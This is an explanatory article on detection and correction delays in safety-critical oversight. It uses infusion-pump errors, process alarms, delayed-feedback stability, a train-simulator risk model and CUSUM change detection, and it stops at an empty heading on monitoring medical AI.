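# Detection delay and correction in safety-critical human-machine oversight

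## What does it mean for a system under oversight to move from safe to risky?

In safety-critical oversight, an *overseer* (a person, a team or an automatic monitor) watches someone or something that could do serious harm and has the power to step in. Air traffic controllers oversee aircraft, control-room operators oversee reactors and refineries, and nurses oversee the pumps that deliver drugs into patients' veins. Most of the time the overseer doesn't need to act, but sometimes the person or machine departs from the behaviour or conditions known to be safe. Such a departure is a *deviation*, whether or not harm follows. The overseer then has to notice the deviation and correct it, and both steps take time. *Detection delay* runs from the start of the deviation until the overseer recognises it. *Correction delay* runs from that recognition until the correction has taken effect. Whether anyone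 gets hurt depends largely on whether the two delays together are shorter than the time the deviation takes to cause harm.

### A pump set ten times too fast

For example, a nurse starts an intravenous drug at 14:00 and sets the pump to 50 millilitres an hour instead of the 5 the doctor ordered. A bedside monitor sounds an alarm if the patient's blood pressure drops too low. A colleague walks past now and then and can read the pump's display. The patient can tolerate the tenfold dose for about an hour before it does irreversible damage.

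The numbers are invented, but similar errors do happen. Patient Safety Solutions' *Infusion Pump Problems* (2019) reports that a nurse at a hospital in Singapore set an infusion of the anaesthetic lignocaine to 41.7 millilitres an hour instead of 4.17, and nobody independently checked the setting. The patient, who was 86, died, and the newsletter says the overdose possibly contributed. The coroner found that it had not and that she died of natural causes, according to theAsianparent's *Too much anesthesia side effects*, which relays a report in The Straits Times. Even second-hand, a coroner's finding should outweigh a newsletter's "possibly", so the patient probably survived the tenfold overdose and died of something else.

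### Safe, risky, accident

The patient in the example is in a safe state until 14:00, when the nurse presses the start button and the system enters a *risky state*. In this state, no harm has occurred yet, but a further event or just the passage of time can lead to an accident, which is when harm occurs.

Safety engineers make the same distinction with the word "hazard". Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, a set of slides on a method for finding dangerous conditions in a design, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. An accident therefore requires both the pump running at 50 and bad conditions around it, such as a frail patient, a monitor with its alarm off or a colleague who has gone to lunch. Without those conditions, the pump can run at the wrong rate for quite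 a while without harming anyone.

A system often becomes risky without causing harm. In a case from *Stop smart pump medication errors*, an emergency nurse set a pump of heparin, a blood thinner, to 1,000 millilitres an hour instead of the ordered 1,000 units an hour, which was 20 millilitres. The patient received more than 17,000 units in under an hour before anyone found the error, but she did not bleed. In a milder case from NursingCenter's *Standardizing Drug Infusions* (2020), a nurse selected the wrong dosing unit and the wrong drug concentration on a pump. The errors did no harm because staff were adjusting the drug according to the patient's blood pressure, and the nurse on the next shift corrected the settings.

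Hospitals have names for incidents that injure no one. *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007), a report on a fatal overdose by the medication-safety institute ISMP Canada, defines a "near miss" in its glossary as an event that never reaches the patient, and a "no harm event" as one that reaches the patient but causes no injury. In either case, the patient may have escaped injury because somebody stepped in or by luck, and a count of injuries alone cannot distinguish the two.

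The absence of accidents is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that a wrongly set pump injures one patient in a hundred, and that the errors are independent. A ward that makes fifty such errors in a year still has a 60% chance (0.99 to the fiftieth power) of ending the year without an injury. A year without injuries from these errors is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely on a ward that makes none of them, which should not settle the matter for anyone who had real doubts. In practice, people tend to treat such a year as proof of safety, and they gradually come to see the risky state as normal.

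### The timeline of one deviation

In the example, the afternoon might go like this.

| Clock | What happens | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The deviation starts: the pump runs at 50 | All clocks start |
| 14:20 | Blood pressure falls through the alarm limit | The monitor can now detect the deviation |
| 14:30 | The colleague reads the display and sees that 50 is wrong | Detection delay ends: 30 minutes |
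| 14:33 | She judges that the infusion has to stop | |
| 14:35 | She stops the pump | |
| 14:50 | Enough of the drug has cleared for the pressure to recover | Correction delay ends: 20 minutes |
| 15:00 | From here on nobody can prevent the harm | *Time available* ends: 60 minutes |

Detection took thirty minutes and correction took twenty, for a total of fifty of the sixty minutes the patient had. If the colleague had come by at 14:45 and done everything else just as well, her correction would have taken effect at 15:05, five minutes too late. A deviation also becomes detectable at different times for different overseers. The monitor could not have detected this one until 14:20, but anyone who looked at the display could have seen the wrong number from the start.

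Chemical engineers have worked this out more formally than medicine has. Their term for the time available is "process safety time". One control-system manual, *Configuring the safety program*, explains it as the time for which a process can be left to its own devices without creating a dangerous situation. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, make a first estimate of it by dividing the distance left by the speed of travel:

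time available ≈ (value at which the hazardous event occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

Akintoye and Harrow applied this to a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. One of its compressors normally discharges gas at 62 °C, the alarm sounds at 80 °C and the design limit is 120 °C. If the temperature climbed by 4 degrees a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have ten minutes between the alarm and the design limit. Real processes do not heat up at a constant rate, so they checked their estimates against a simulation of the plant.

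The formula counts time from the alarm, while the quoted industry standard and the definition of time available in the table above count it from the original failure. The difference is the time taken to climb from 62 to 80 degrees, before the alarm sounds. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, uses *Alarm Response Time* for the interval from the condition turning abnormal to the start of the alarm. The time left for the operator, from the alarm to the point when somebody has to act, is the *Operator Response Time*.

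In the remaining time, the operator has to complete four steps, which Akintoye and Harrow list as "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act". Under the guideline they follow, a plant can count an operator's response to an alarm as a safety protection only if the operator has at least 20 to 30 minutes. The time was well below that in all three upsets they simulated. They concluded that an alarm would not work as a safety layer in those cases, however good the operator.

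The detection delay can also continue after an alarm sounds, if staff misread it. *Local anesthetic overdose during nurse-led epidural analgesia due to occlusion alarm misinterpretation* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an intensive care nurse who had to give 5 millilitres of anaesthetic through a fine catheter near the patient's spine. The pump's blockage alarm kept sounding. The nurse thought this meant that no drug was getting in, so she or he cleared the alarm each time and continued, and about 10 millilitres went in over less than five minutes. Nobody recognised the overdose until about five minutes later, when the patient's blood pressure had fallen from 129/80 to 80/40. Staff stopped the infusion and gave fluids and a drug to raise his blood pressure, which recovered within about ten minutes. Feeling returned to his legs within half an hour, and he had no lasting harm.

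In the Canadian case, the time available to correct the error ran out. A nurse programmed a pump of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, at 28.8 millilitres an hour instead of 1.2, and a second nurse confirmed the setting. The infusion began at about 14:30, and the patient went back to the residence where she was staying. About four hours later she heard the pump beeping and found that the bag, meant to last four days, was empty. A supervisor disconnected the pump, but there was no antidote at the time, and the doctor on call advised that nothing could be done. The patient felt well the next morning but died three weeks later.

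So the time available for correction can end long before any harm is visible. When it ended for this patient is unclear. ISMP Canada lists treatments that might have reduced the overdose's effects, including filtering the blood, which would have had to start within hours. The pump ran at 24 times the intended rate, so each hour of detection delay gave her another day's dose. The clinic's immediate response was to keep such patients on site for an hour after the infusion starts and then have a nurse recheck the pump. The new rule limits the detection delay to about an hour, and so the overdose to about one day's dose, though someone could still enter a wrong rate.

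### Who watches whom

Oversight comes in four arrangements, depending on which side is human.

The plant operator who answers alarms is a person over a machine.

A "smart" infusion pump is a machine that oversees a person. It stores a library of drugs with dose limits, and it warns the nurse or rejects the setting when a setting falls outside them. This check works only when people use the library. The heparin nurse had run the pump in its standard mode, which skips the dose check. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 63*, a warning to American hospitals, describes a serious injury after someone entered a wrong flow rate without using the library.

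When a nurse takes over a shift and looks at the pump, one person is overseeing another's work. This worked in NursingCenter's case but failed in one from Pharmacy Times' *Infusion pump errors are avoidable*. In that case, a nurse accidentally restarted a fentanyl infusion and silenced the alarm, and the evening nurse did not notice which drug was running. Several hours passed before the patient's blood pressure dropped.

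Automatic systems monitor other machines where people would react too slowly, or as a final safeguard if people fail to act. Many chemical plants have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and valves, that shuts the process down if the ordinary control system fails to keep it within safe limits. In a timeline from the refining trade journal PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), the operator's alarm comes before the automatic shutdown, so the shutdown has to work in the remaining time. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, both layers failed. A faulty level sensor kept the high-level alarm from sounding, the independent switch that should have cut off the inflow did not work, and the tank overflowed and an explosion followed.

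Watching and intervening are separate abilities, and not every overseer has both. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for the capacity to act before or while a system runs, and "oversight" for governance and for detecting and remedying what has gone wrong. They add that oversight meant to prevent a failure ultimately needs control. The bedside monitor in the example lacks control because it can sound an alarm but cannot stop the pump. It therefore shortens only the detection delay, and only if somebody is within earshot.

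Three further terms describe what protects the patient until the overseer detects and corrects a deviation. *Slack* is spare time, staff, stock or capacity that lets a deviation continue for a while without harm. *Redundancy* means more than one component or person can do the same job, so one failure is not enough to cause harm. A *double-check* is a second verification of an action or result, and it is independent only if the second checker has not seen the first checker's answer.

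### Slips, mistakes, violations and malice

A pump can end up at 50 for different reasons. The usual classification comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Understanding adverse events* (1995) separates failures of execution from failures of planning. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly, for example by meaning to enter 5.0 and missing the decimal point. A lapse is a step left out, as when the nurse in the fluorouracil case forgot one division and calculated the volume for a day instead of an hour. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong, as when the epidural nurse misunderstood the alarm and acted sensibly on that misunderstanding.

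It is not always easy to tell a slip from a mistake from outside. In Patient Safety Solutions' account of the Singapore case, the nurse accidentally typed a dose into the rate field, which sounds like a slip. In the coroner's account, the nurse had confused milligrams with millilitres, which is closer to a mistake.

Reason separates violations from errors because he sees errors as problems of handling information and violations as problems of motivation. A nurse who knows the rule about the drug library but skips it to save time commits an ordinary violation, without wishing anyone ill. Patient Safety Solutions cites one hospital system where, two months after new smart pumps were introduced, staff outside intensive care were still bypassing the library 34% of the time, often for infusions they considered low risk.

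Many classifications divide human failure only into unintentional error and deliberate violation. *Degradation and Failure Mechanisms of Complex Systems* (Parhizkar, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) does this, which puts a nurse who skips a check to save two minutes in the same class as one who sets out to poison a patient. These cases are very different for oversight. *Honest error* covers slips, lapses, mistakes and knowing violations, as long as the person did not intend the harm. *Malice* is a deviation that someone chooses in order to cause harm or gain an illicit advantage, taking the protections into account. For example, a malicious nurse plans around the monitor and the colleague's rounds.

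Some safety engineers include intentional harm from the start. *UMich Aero Lecture*, one set of aerospace lecture slides, counts both intentional and inadvertent losses as accidents. Medical incident analysis mostly leaves intentional harm out. ISMP Canada's method assumes that nobody involved meant to cause harm and that anyone else in the same circumstances would have arrived at the same outcome. Those assumptions are a reasonable place to start when someone missed a division in calculating a rate, but not when a poisoner set it, since most people in the same circumstances would not have chosen that rate.

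## How much risk does each hour of delay add?

How much risk an hour of delay adds depends on how the harm comes about. Harm may require a further event, or the passage of time may be enough to cause it. Some deviations also grow as they continue, and correcting these late can itself do damage. A simple model covers each case, and the examples use invented numbers.

### A race between harm and correction

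In a workshop, somebody leaves the guard off a saw about once every 100 days. While the guard is off, the saw injures someone on average once every 50 days. A supervisor walks through now and then and puts the guard back. The deviation ends when someone is injured or the supervisor replaces the guard, whichever comes first.

Three rates describe this race. Deviations start at rate λ (lambda), here 0.01 a day. While one lasts, harm strikes at rate h, here 0.02 a day, and correction arrives at rate μ (mu), which is one divided by the mean delay. A rate of 0.02 a day means that each day carries about a 2% chance of harm, however long the guard has already been off. The odds that harm comes before correction are h to μ, so:

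chance of harm per deviation = h ÷ (h + μ)

If the supervisor takes one day on average, μ is 1 and the chance is 0.02 ÷ 1.02, or about 2%. If she takes ten days, μ is 0.1 and the chance is 17%.

The same rates give the average time until somebody gets hurt. With a mean delay of one day, it takes 51 deviations on average to produce an injury (1.02 ÷ 0.02). Each deviation takes 100 days to come along and lasts just under a day, so the first injury comes after 51 × 100.98 days, or 5,150 days. In symbols:

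mean time to an accident = (h + μ) ÷ h × [1 ÷ λ + 1 ÷ (h + μ)] = (h + μ + λ) ÷ (h × λ)

With a mean delay of ten days, it takes only six deviations to produce an injury, and the workshop's mean time to an injury falls from fourteen years to less than two (650 days).

Preventing deviations and correcting them sooner reduce the risk by almost the same amount. If the workers forget the guard half as often, the mean time to an injury rises from 5,150 days to 10,250. If they forget it as often as before but the supervisor corrects them twice as fast, the mean rises to 10,150. The workshop should probably start with whichever is cheaper.

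So far, the delay has been a single number, but harm can strike either before detection or between detection and correction. If detection happens at rate δ (delta) and correction then happens at rate κ (kappa), the workers have to get through both periods unhurt:

chance of harm = 1 − [δ ÷ (δ + h)] × [κ ÷ (κ + h)]

Suppose the supervisor notices the missing guard after one day on average, but a replacement takes five days to arrive and people keep using the saw. The chance of harm is 11%. A camera that detects the missing guard instantly would only reduce this to 9%, and so would getting the replacement one day sooner. If the replacement took one day instead of five, the chance would be 4%. Spending money on faster detection therefore does little to reduce risk when most of the delay is in correction.

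The formula uses the same risk per hour before and after detection, but the risk can fall before the saw is fixed. If the supervisor hangs a sign on the saw and this cuts the risk per hour by 90% while everyone waits for the part, the chance of harm drops from 11% to 3%, even though neither delay changes.

### A deadline

In the earlier pump example, an hour of the overdose was enough to cause harm without another unlucky event. A deadline describes this better than a race does, because harm occurs if and only if the total delay exceeds the time available, A.

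The chance of harm then depends on how the delays vary. The simplest assumption is that they follow an exponential distribution, which means that the overseer is as likely to finish in the next hour as in any other, however long the deviation has lasted. If the mean delay is d:

chance of harm = exp(−A ÷ d)

With five days available, a mean delay of one day gives a 0.7% chance of harm and a mean delay of ten days gives 61%. The table compares this with the saw and shows how many percentage points of risk one more hour of mean delay adds.

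| Mean delay | Race (h = 0.02 a day): chance of harm | One more hour adds | Deadline (A = 5 days): chance of harm | One more hour adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1.0% | 0.08 | under 0.01% | 0.004 |
| 1 day | 2.0% | 0.08 | 0.7% | 0.14 |
| 2.5 days | 4.8% | 0.08 | 14% | 0.45 |
| 5 days | 9.1% | 0.07 | 37% | 0.31 |
| 10 days | 17% | 0.06 | 61% | 0.13 |

If harm could happen at any time before the correction, each hour of delay adds about the same risk, roughly the hourly rate of harm. If the correction must arrive before a fixed deadline, the risk added by an extra hour of average delay depends on how fast the overseer already is. The extra hour adds almost no risk when the overseer is very fast. It adds the most when the average delay is half the time available, and less again when the overseer is so slow that most corrections already come too late. With a five-day deadline, saving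 an hour therefore reduces risk over a hundred times as much for an overseer who averages 2.5 days as for one who averages 12 hours.

Harm can still be common when the average delay is shorter than the time available. In the pump example, correction took 20 of the 60 minutes, which left 40 for detection. If colleagues passed at random and noticed the wrong setting after 30 minutes on average, the mean total delay would be 50 minutes. But the chance that detection took more than 40 minutes would be exp(−40 ÷ 30), or 0.26, so about a quarter of such patients would come to harm. Halving the mean detection delay to 15 minutes would reduce that to 7%.

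The reason is that the delays vary so much. An overseer who always takes exactly four days never misses a five-day deadline, but one whose delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of four days misses it 29% of the time. The spread hardly matters in the race between correction and injury. The chance of harm is 18% if the saw's guard is always off for exactly ten days, and 17% if the delay varies exponentially around a ten-day average. So anyone facing a deadline should care most about their slowest responses, which an average doesn't show.

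Cars that sometimes hand control back to the driver have only a few seconds to do so. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, describe a car that forecasts the road and the driver's condition a few steps ahead, for example ten half-second steps. They require the forecast to cover at least the driver's reaction time plus a safety buffer. The buffer has to be long enough for slow drivers.

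### Inspections and hidden faults

A cut-off switch like the one that failed at Buncefield does nothing on an ordinary day, so staff can't tell whether it works without testing it. If they test it at regular intervals of length T, a fault can begin at any point between two tests. On average it begins halfway through, so it lasts T/2 before the next test reveals it.

Reliability engineers use this to estimate how much of the time a protection is out of action. If faults arise at rate λ, the chance of one in any interval is about λT, and it then lasts for half the interval on average:

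share of time out of action ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

Suppose a switch that keeps a tank from overfilling breaks once in ten years on average. It's out of action about 5% of the time with yearly tests and 0.4% with monthly tests. If the tank would overfill twice a year and only the switch can stop it, the tank spills on average once every ten years with yearly tests and once every 120 years with monthly tests. These figures use the approximation λT ÷ 2, where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests. The approximation works only while λT is small. With a test every ten years, it gives 50%, while the exact figure, 1 − [1 − exp(−λT)] ÷ (λT), is 37%.

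The rule also assumes that the test always finds the fault. If each test misses it half the time, faults survive one test on average, so the mean detection delay triples from half an interval to one and a half.

Regular inspection has a further advantage when there is a deadline. Inspections every five days detect faults after 2.5 days on average and five days at most. If correction is immediate and the time available is five days, no fault outlasts the deadline. Under random visits with the same mean delay, 14% of faults would. The Canadian clinic's recheck after an hour has the same advantage. Regular inspection loses this advantage if the interval is too long. With inspections every ten days, half the faults last beyond five days, compared with 37% under random visits with the same mean delay. The interval plus the correction time therefore has to fit within the time available.

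### Deviations that grow

A correction that arrives soon enough always helps in the race and the deadline, but it may not help when the overseer has to steer a system back and sees only where it was some time ago.

Suppose the liquid in a tank is 10 centimetres too high. Every hour, an operator reads a gauge that shows the level from an hour earlier. She removes the excess it shows, or adds liquid if it shows too little. She removes 10 centimetres and the level is now right, but the gauge still shows 10 too high, so she removes another 10. The level is now 10 too low, and it will keep swinging between 10 too high and 10 too low as long as she continues. If she removed one and a half times the excess shown, the swings would grow. If she removed only a quarter of it, the level would settle, with hourly excesses of 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9 and so on.

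The excess in this tank doesn't grow by itself, so late corrections cause all the instability. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) shows that if a correction of strength b is applied continuously after a delay τ (tau), the system settles if and only if b × τ is below π ÷ 2, about 1.57, so a stronger correction requires a shorter delay.

Now suppose that the deviation x does grow by itself, at rate a. The overseer pushes back in proportion to the deviation, as it was τ ago:

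rate of change of x = a × x(now) − b × x(τ ago)

Two conditions have to hold for x to shrink to zero, as *Variable-delay feedback control of unstable steady states in retarded time-delayed systems* (2010) proves for equations of this kind. The correction has to be stronger than the growth (b greater than a), and the delay has to be below a critical value. To find that value, look for the borderline case in which x swings steadily, neither growing nor shrinking. If it swings as cos(ωt), where ω (omega) sets the speed of the swing, the equation holds only if

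a = b × cos(ωτ) and ω = b × sin(ωτ)

Squaring and adding these gives ω = √(b² − a²), so the critical delay is arccos(a ÷ b) ÷ √(b² − a²).

For a deviation that grows by 0.1 a day, doubling about every week, a correction of strength 0.5 tolerates a delay of 2.8 days. A correction of strength 0.2 tolerates 6 days, and one of 0.11 tolerates 9.4. As b falls towards a, the critical delay approaches 1 ÷ a, here ten days, and no choice of b gets beyond that. Hence the rule for simple proportional correction:

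a × delay must be below 1

An overseer close to this limit can safely make only a weak correction, which takes a long time to work.

The rule applies to steering. An overseer who can shut the system down only has to do so before the deviation becomes harmful. A deviation that grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per day reaches ten times its starting size in about 23 days. If it becomes harmful at that size, a shutdown on day 20 is still in time. Proportional steering of the same deviation fails if every adjustment is more than ten days late, so the ability to shut the system down is especially valuable when feedback is slow.

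Stick balancing is a standard example in research on delay. A stick upright on a fingertip starts to fall as soon as it tilts, and falls faster the further it has tilted. The person balancing it sees the tilt and moves their hand, but only after a reaction delay. Leong and Doyle (2016) point out in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* that a short stick is harder to balance than a long one, which anybody can check with an extendable pointer. The short stick's tilt grows at a higher rate, so the person has less time to correct it.

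In *Virtual stick balancing*, Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019) measured this with 27 people who balanced a simulated stick with a computer mouse. Every stick looked 23 centimetres tall on the screen but fell as a stick of the chosen length would. The experimenters added delay in steps of 50 milliseconds, up to 300. At each step they searched for the shortest stick a person could keep within 20 degrees of vertical for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts.

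In theory, the shortest stick a person can balance has length ¾ × g × τ², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and τ is the total delay. Participants' own reaction delay averaged 270 milliseconds, measured in a test where the stick disappeared for half a second and then reappeared, and the equipment added another 122 milliseconds. The theoretical minimum was therefore about 1.1 metres before any further delay was added and 3.5 metres with the full added delay. Every participant needed a stick longer than the theoretical minimum, which Kovacs and colleagues attribute to imprecise perception and movement. But the shortest length participants could balance grew roughly as the square of the delay, with a good fit for 21 of the 27 participants.

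This square law has the same form as the rule above. A stick four times as long has half the growth rate, so twice the delay requires four times the length, and growth rate times delay stays the same. The limit on this product is √2, about 1.4, rather than 1, because the stick has momentum and the balancer has to respond to its speed as well as its angle.

Delay also does harm when it is well below the limit. Any overseer measures the system with some error, and a delayed correction passes that error on. Leong and Doyle prove that, in the worst case, every controller of an unstable system amplifies measurement errors by a factor of at least exp(growth rate × delay). With their figures for a stick whose effective length is one metre, the minimum factor is 2.6 at a delay of 0.3 seconds and 4.9 at 0.5 seconds. Skill can lower this minimum only by shortening the delay. They use the same mathematics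 to explain why balancers who are close to their limit make larger swings.

A delay matters much less when it is short compared with the time the problem takes to grow. Zgonnikov, Lubashevsky and colleagues modelled a heavily damped stick, which falls slowly and without momentum, in *To react or not to react* (2014). They concluded that a small enough delay affects only the size of the stick's swings.

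### A model fitted to a train simulator

Real systems have more than one risky state. Lanzilotta and Sheridan (1999), in *Human Factors Phase IV*, a report for the US Federal Railroad Administration, modelled a high-speed train with 128 possible states and a collision with a road vehicle stuck on a level crossing. Their data came from an experiment on automation in which people drove a simulated train.

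Lanzilotta and Sheridan divided 96 recorded sessions into one-second steps and counted how often the system moved from each state to each of the others. Five conditions defined the state: whether a vehicle blocked the crossing, whether the train could still stop before reaching it, whether the service brakes were on, whether the emergency brakes were on, and how much of the driving was automatic. They used a Markov model, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

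They used these chances to calculate the mean time to a collision from every state. This is one second plus the average of the mean times from the states the system might be in a second later. That gives 128 equations, which a computer solved in under ten seconds. For the two-state saw, the same method again gives 5,150 days. They then took one divided by the mean time as the risk per second.

On a clear track with the driver in manual control, the mean time to a collision was about 27,000 seconds, or seven and a half hours. It was 6 seconds in the riskiest state, when a vehicle was on the crossing, the train was too close to stop and the driver was using the service brakes. The experiment was designed to produce far more collisions than would be acceptable on a real railway.

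These figures show a clear deadline. When the driver was braking for a blocked crossing and the emergency brakes could still stop the train in time, the mean time to a collision was about 24,900 seconds, barely shorter than on a clear track. It dropped to 6 seconds when the train was a little closer to the crossing.

But the mean of 24,900 seconds makes the earlier state look safer than it was. It is about 9% below the clear-track figure, which suggests that roughly one train in eleven in that state soon collided. The other ten went back to hours of normal driving, which dominate the average. The saw example has the same problem. Starting with the guard off, the mean time to an injury is 5,050 days, hardly different from 5,150. The chance that the current deviation ends in harm is a much better guide to whether to hurry than the mean time to an accident.

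The ranking of states also needs care because the model describes what tended to follow each state, not what each action caused. A train too close to stop had a mean time of 11 seconds with no brakes on and 6 seconds with the service brakes on. This is presumably because drivers braked when they were about to hit something, not because braking made a collision more likely.

As a check, Lanzilotta and Sheridan added up the estimated risk over all the sessions and got 36.7 collisions, compared with the 32 that actually happened. They considered this a good match, but they had fitted the model to those same 32 collisions, so the match is only weak evidence that the model would predict new ones well.

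The record of near-collisions may be the more useful result, because a count of collisions would leave them out. One driver got into five moderately risky situations over four sessions and recovered from all of them. Another had one session with very little risk but collided in two others.

The method needs data from accidents, though. Until the recordings included some collisions, the model assigned almost the same risk to every state. Each additional yes-or-no condition also doubles the number of states, and with 1999 computers the practical limit was about 15 conditions. On a real railway, the shortage of accidents is the harder problem because faster computers don't solve it.

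### What the models leave out

Constant rates are the least realistic assumption in the race model. A missing guard may become more dangerous as people get used to working without it, or less dangerous as they learn to keep their hands away. The chance of detection rarely stays constant either. A deviation that has gone unnoticed for a month is probably one that this overseer is bad at noticing, so the remaining wait is longer than the average suggests.

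The race and the deadline also each describe a single deviation. If several start together, the same supervisor has to handle them all, so each goes uncorrected for longer. Delays are then longest when the danger is greatest, and estimates based on ordinary days will be too optimistic.

The growth model treats the overseer as too mechanical. People balancing a stick alternate between almost no movement and bursts of correction, according to *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart*. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* concludes that people doing that task relied on delayed feedback alone, but that balancing may require prediction when much of the sensory information is missing. An overseer who can predict well doesn't have to work from old readings, so the limit of 1 on growth times delay doesn't necessarily apply to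 all oversight.

The model also uses a single fixed delay, which is a cautious assumption for systems that don't grow by themselves. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that if such a system's feedback loop is stable with one fixed delay, it is also stable when each correction blends older and newer readings with the same mean delay. The proof does not cover an overseer whose delay changes from day to day.

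All three models leave out overseers' responses to false alarms, which usually become more common as detection gets faster. They also treat the start of a deviation as random and unaffected by the overseer's habits. But someone who wanted to cause harm would learn when the supervisor makes her rounds and remove the safety guard just after she leaves.

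## How fast can a deviation be detected without constant false alarms?

An overseer can always detect deviations sooner by reacting to weaker signs of trouble, but then more of the alarms will be false, and people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. "Quickest change detection" is the statistical theory of how short the detection delay can be for a given rate of false alarms.

In the standard version of this problem, a stream of readings varies randomly in a fixed way until an unknown moment, then in a different way. After each reading, a rule determines whether to raise an alarm, using only the readings so far. A good rule raises the alarm soon after the change and rarely before it.

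*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with simulated readings. After the 500th reading, their average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter), which is too small to see in a plot. The paper's detection rule caught the change after 60 readings. Halving the alarm threshold would have caught it much sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at reading 112. How long a 60-reading delay lasts depends on how often readings are taken, from two months at one a day to one second at 60 a second.

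### Adding up weak evidence

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single reading is far from normal, for example by three standard deviations. It ignores all earlier readings, so a small but lasting shift can escape it for a long time. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the evidence up instead, in what is now known as the cumulative-sum or CUSUM rule. To detect a rise of one standard deviation:

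1. Express each reading as its distance above the normal average, in standard deviations.
2. Subtract 0.5, which is half the rise to be detected.
3. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 4.

In symbols, with x for the distance, k for the amount subtracted and h for the threshold:

new total = max(0, old total + x − k), with an alarm when the total reaches h

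Suppose a pump should deliver 5 millilitres an hour, and hourly measurements vary around that rate with a standard deviation of 0.1. After the fifth measurement, the pump starts delivering 5.1.

| Reading | Measured | Distance (x) | x − 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.03 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.09 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4.89 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.12 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
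| 5 | 4.96 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 6 (pump now at 5.1) | 5.14 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 5.06 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 5.21 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 5.03 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.18 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 11 | 5.10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.2: alarm |

The alarm comes on the sixth reading after the change. No single reading was more than 2.1 standard deviations from normal, so the three-standard-deviation rule would have missed the change. If the pump had stayed at 5, this chart would have raised a false alarm about once in 340 readings, or once a fortnight.

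The overseer keeps a second total with the signs reversed to catch falls as well. According to a table from the statistics-software maker JMP, a common version of this method with a threshold of 5 raises a false alarm every 465 readings on average and detects a shift of one standard deviation after an average of 10.4 readings. The single-reading rule takes 44 readings to detect the same shift, even though it raises more false alarms (one every 370 readings).

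Subtracting half the shift makes the total a measure of the evidence for a shift. For normally distributed data, a reading x is exp(x − 0.5) times as likely after a rise of one standard deviation as before it. Reading 6, for instance, is exp(0.9), or about 2.5, times as likely if the pump has shifted. The total is the sum of the logarithms of these ratios. The logarithms average below zero before the change and above zero after it, so the total stays near zero until the change and then climbs.

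### The best possible delay

Page found CUSUM by intuition, and the proofs that it was optimal came later. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reports that Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, did much of his early work on change detection with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1971 Lorden measured each rule by its worst-case average delay, which is the average delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable readings. He proved that as false alarms become very rare, no rule can improve on CUSUM's delay by more than a negligible fraction. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025, *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*). Both results assume that the readings are independent and that the overseer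 knows how they vary before and after the change.

Lorden's result also gives the approximate size of the delay:

delay ≈ ln(mean number of readings between false alarms) ÷ D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount that a reading adds to the log-likelihood total once the change has happened. After a rise of one standard deviation, x averages 1, so D is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For a shift of δ standard deviations, D is δ² ÷ 2. A threshold of ln(1,000), or 6.9, is enough to keep false alarms to one in 1,000 readings. If each reading adds 0.5 on average, the total takes about 14 readings to reach that threshold. A shift of half a standard deviation adds only 0.125 per reading on average, so it takes about 55.

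These figures are too high, because a lower threshold would already keep false alarms down to one in 1,000. A closer approximation for normal data uses two equations, where u is roughly the threshold:

mean readings between false alarms ≈ (exp(u) − u − 1) ÷ D

delay ≈ (exp(−u) + u − 1) ÷ D

Solving the first for u and putting it into the second gives the last column below.

| Shift (standard deviations) | D | Delay by the simple formula | Delay by the closer approximation |
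|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 31 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 221 | 83 |

Small deviations are therefore found late, however good the detection rule is. Halving the shift roughly triples the delay at this false-alarm rate, and the factor approaches four as false alarms become rarer. A small deviation can also do more total harm before detection than a large one. If harm is proportional to the size of the deviation, a shift of one standard deviation does 10 units of harm before detection, and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation does 21 (83 × 0.25).

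Reducing false alarms adds comparatively little delay. Making them ten times rarer delays detection by about 5 more readings for a shift of one standard deviation, and about 18 more for a shift of half a standard deviation.

If false alarms average one per 1,000 readings, the chance of at least one in the next 1,000 is about 63%. Huang and Veeravalli point out that even at a low rate, this chance approaches certainty over a long enough run, so they let the threshold rise slowly with time. They also replace the average delay with a limit that the delay should rarely exceed, which better suits an overseer with a deadline.

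### Monitoring medical AI

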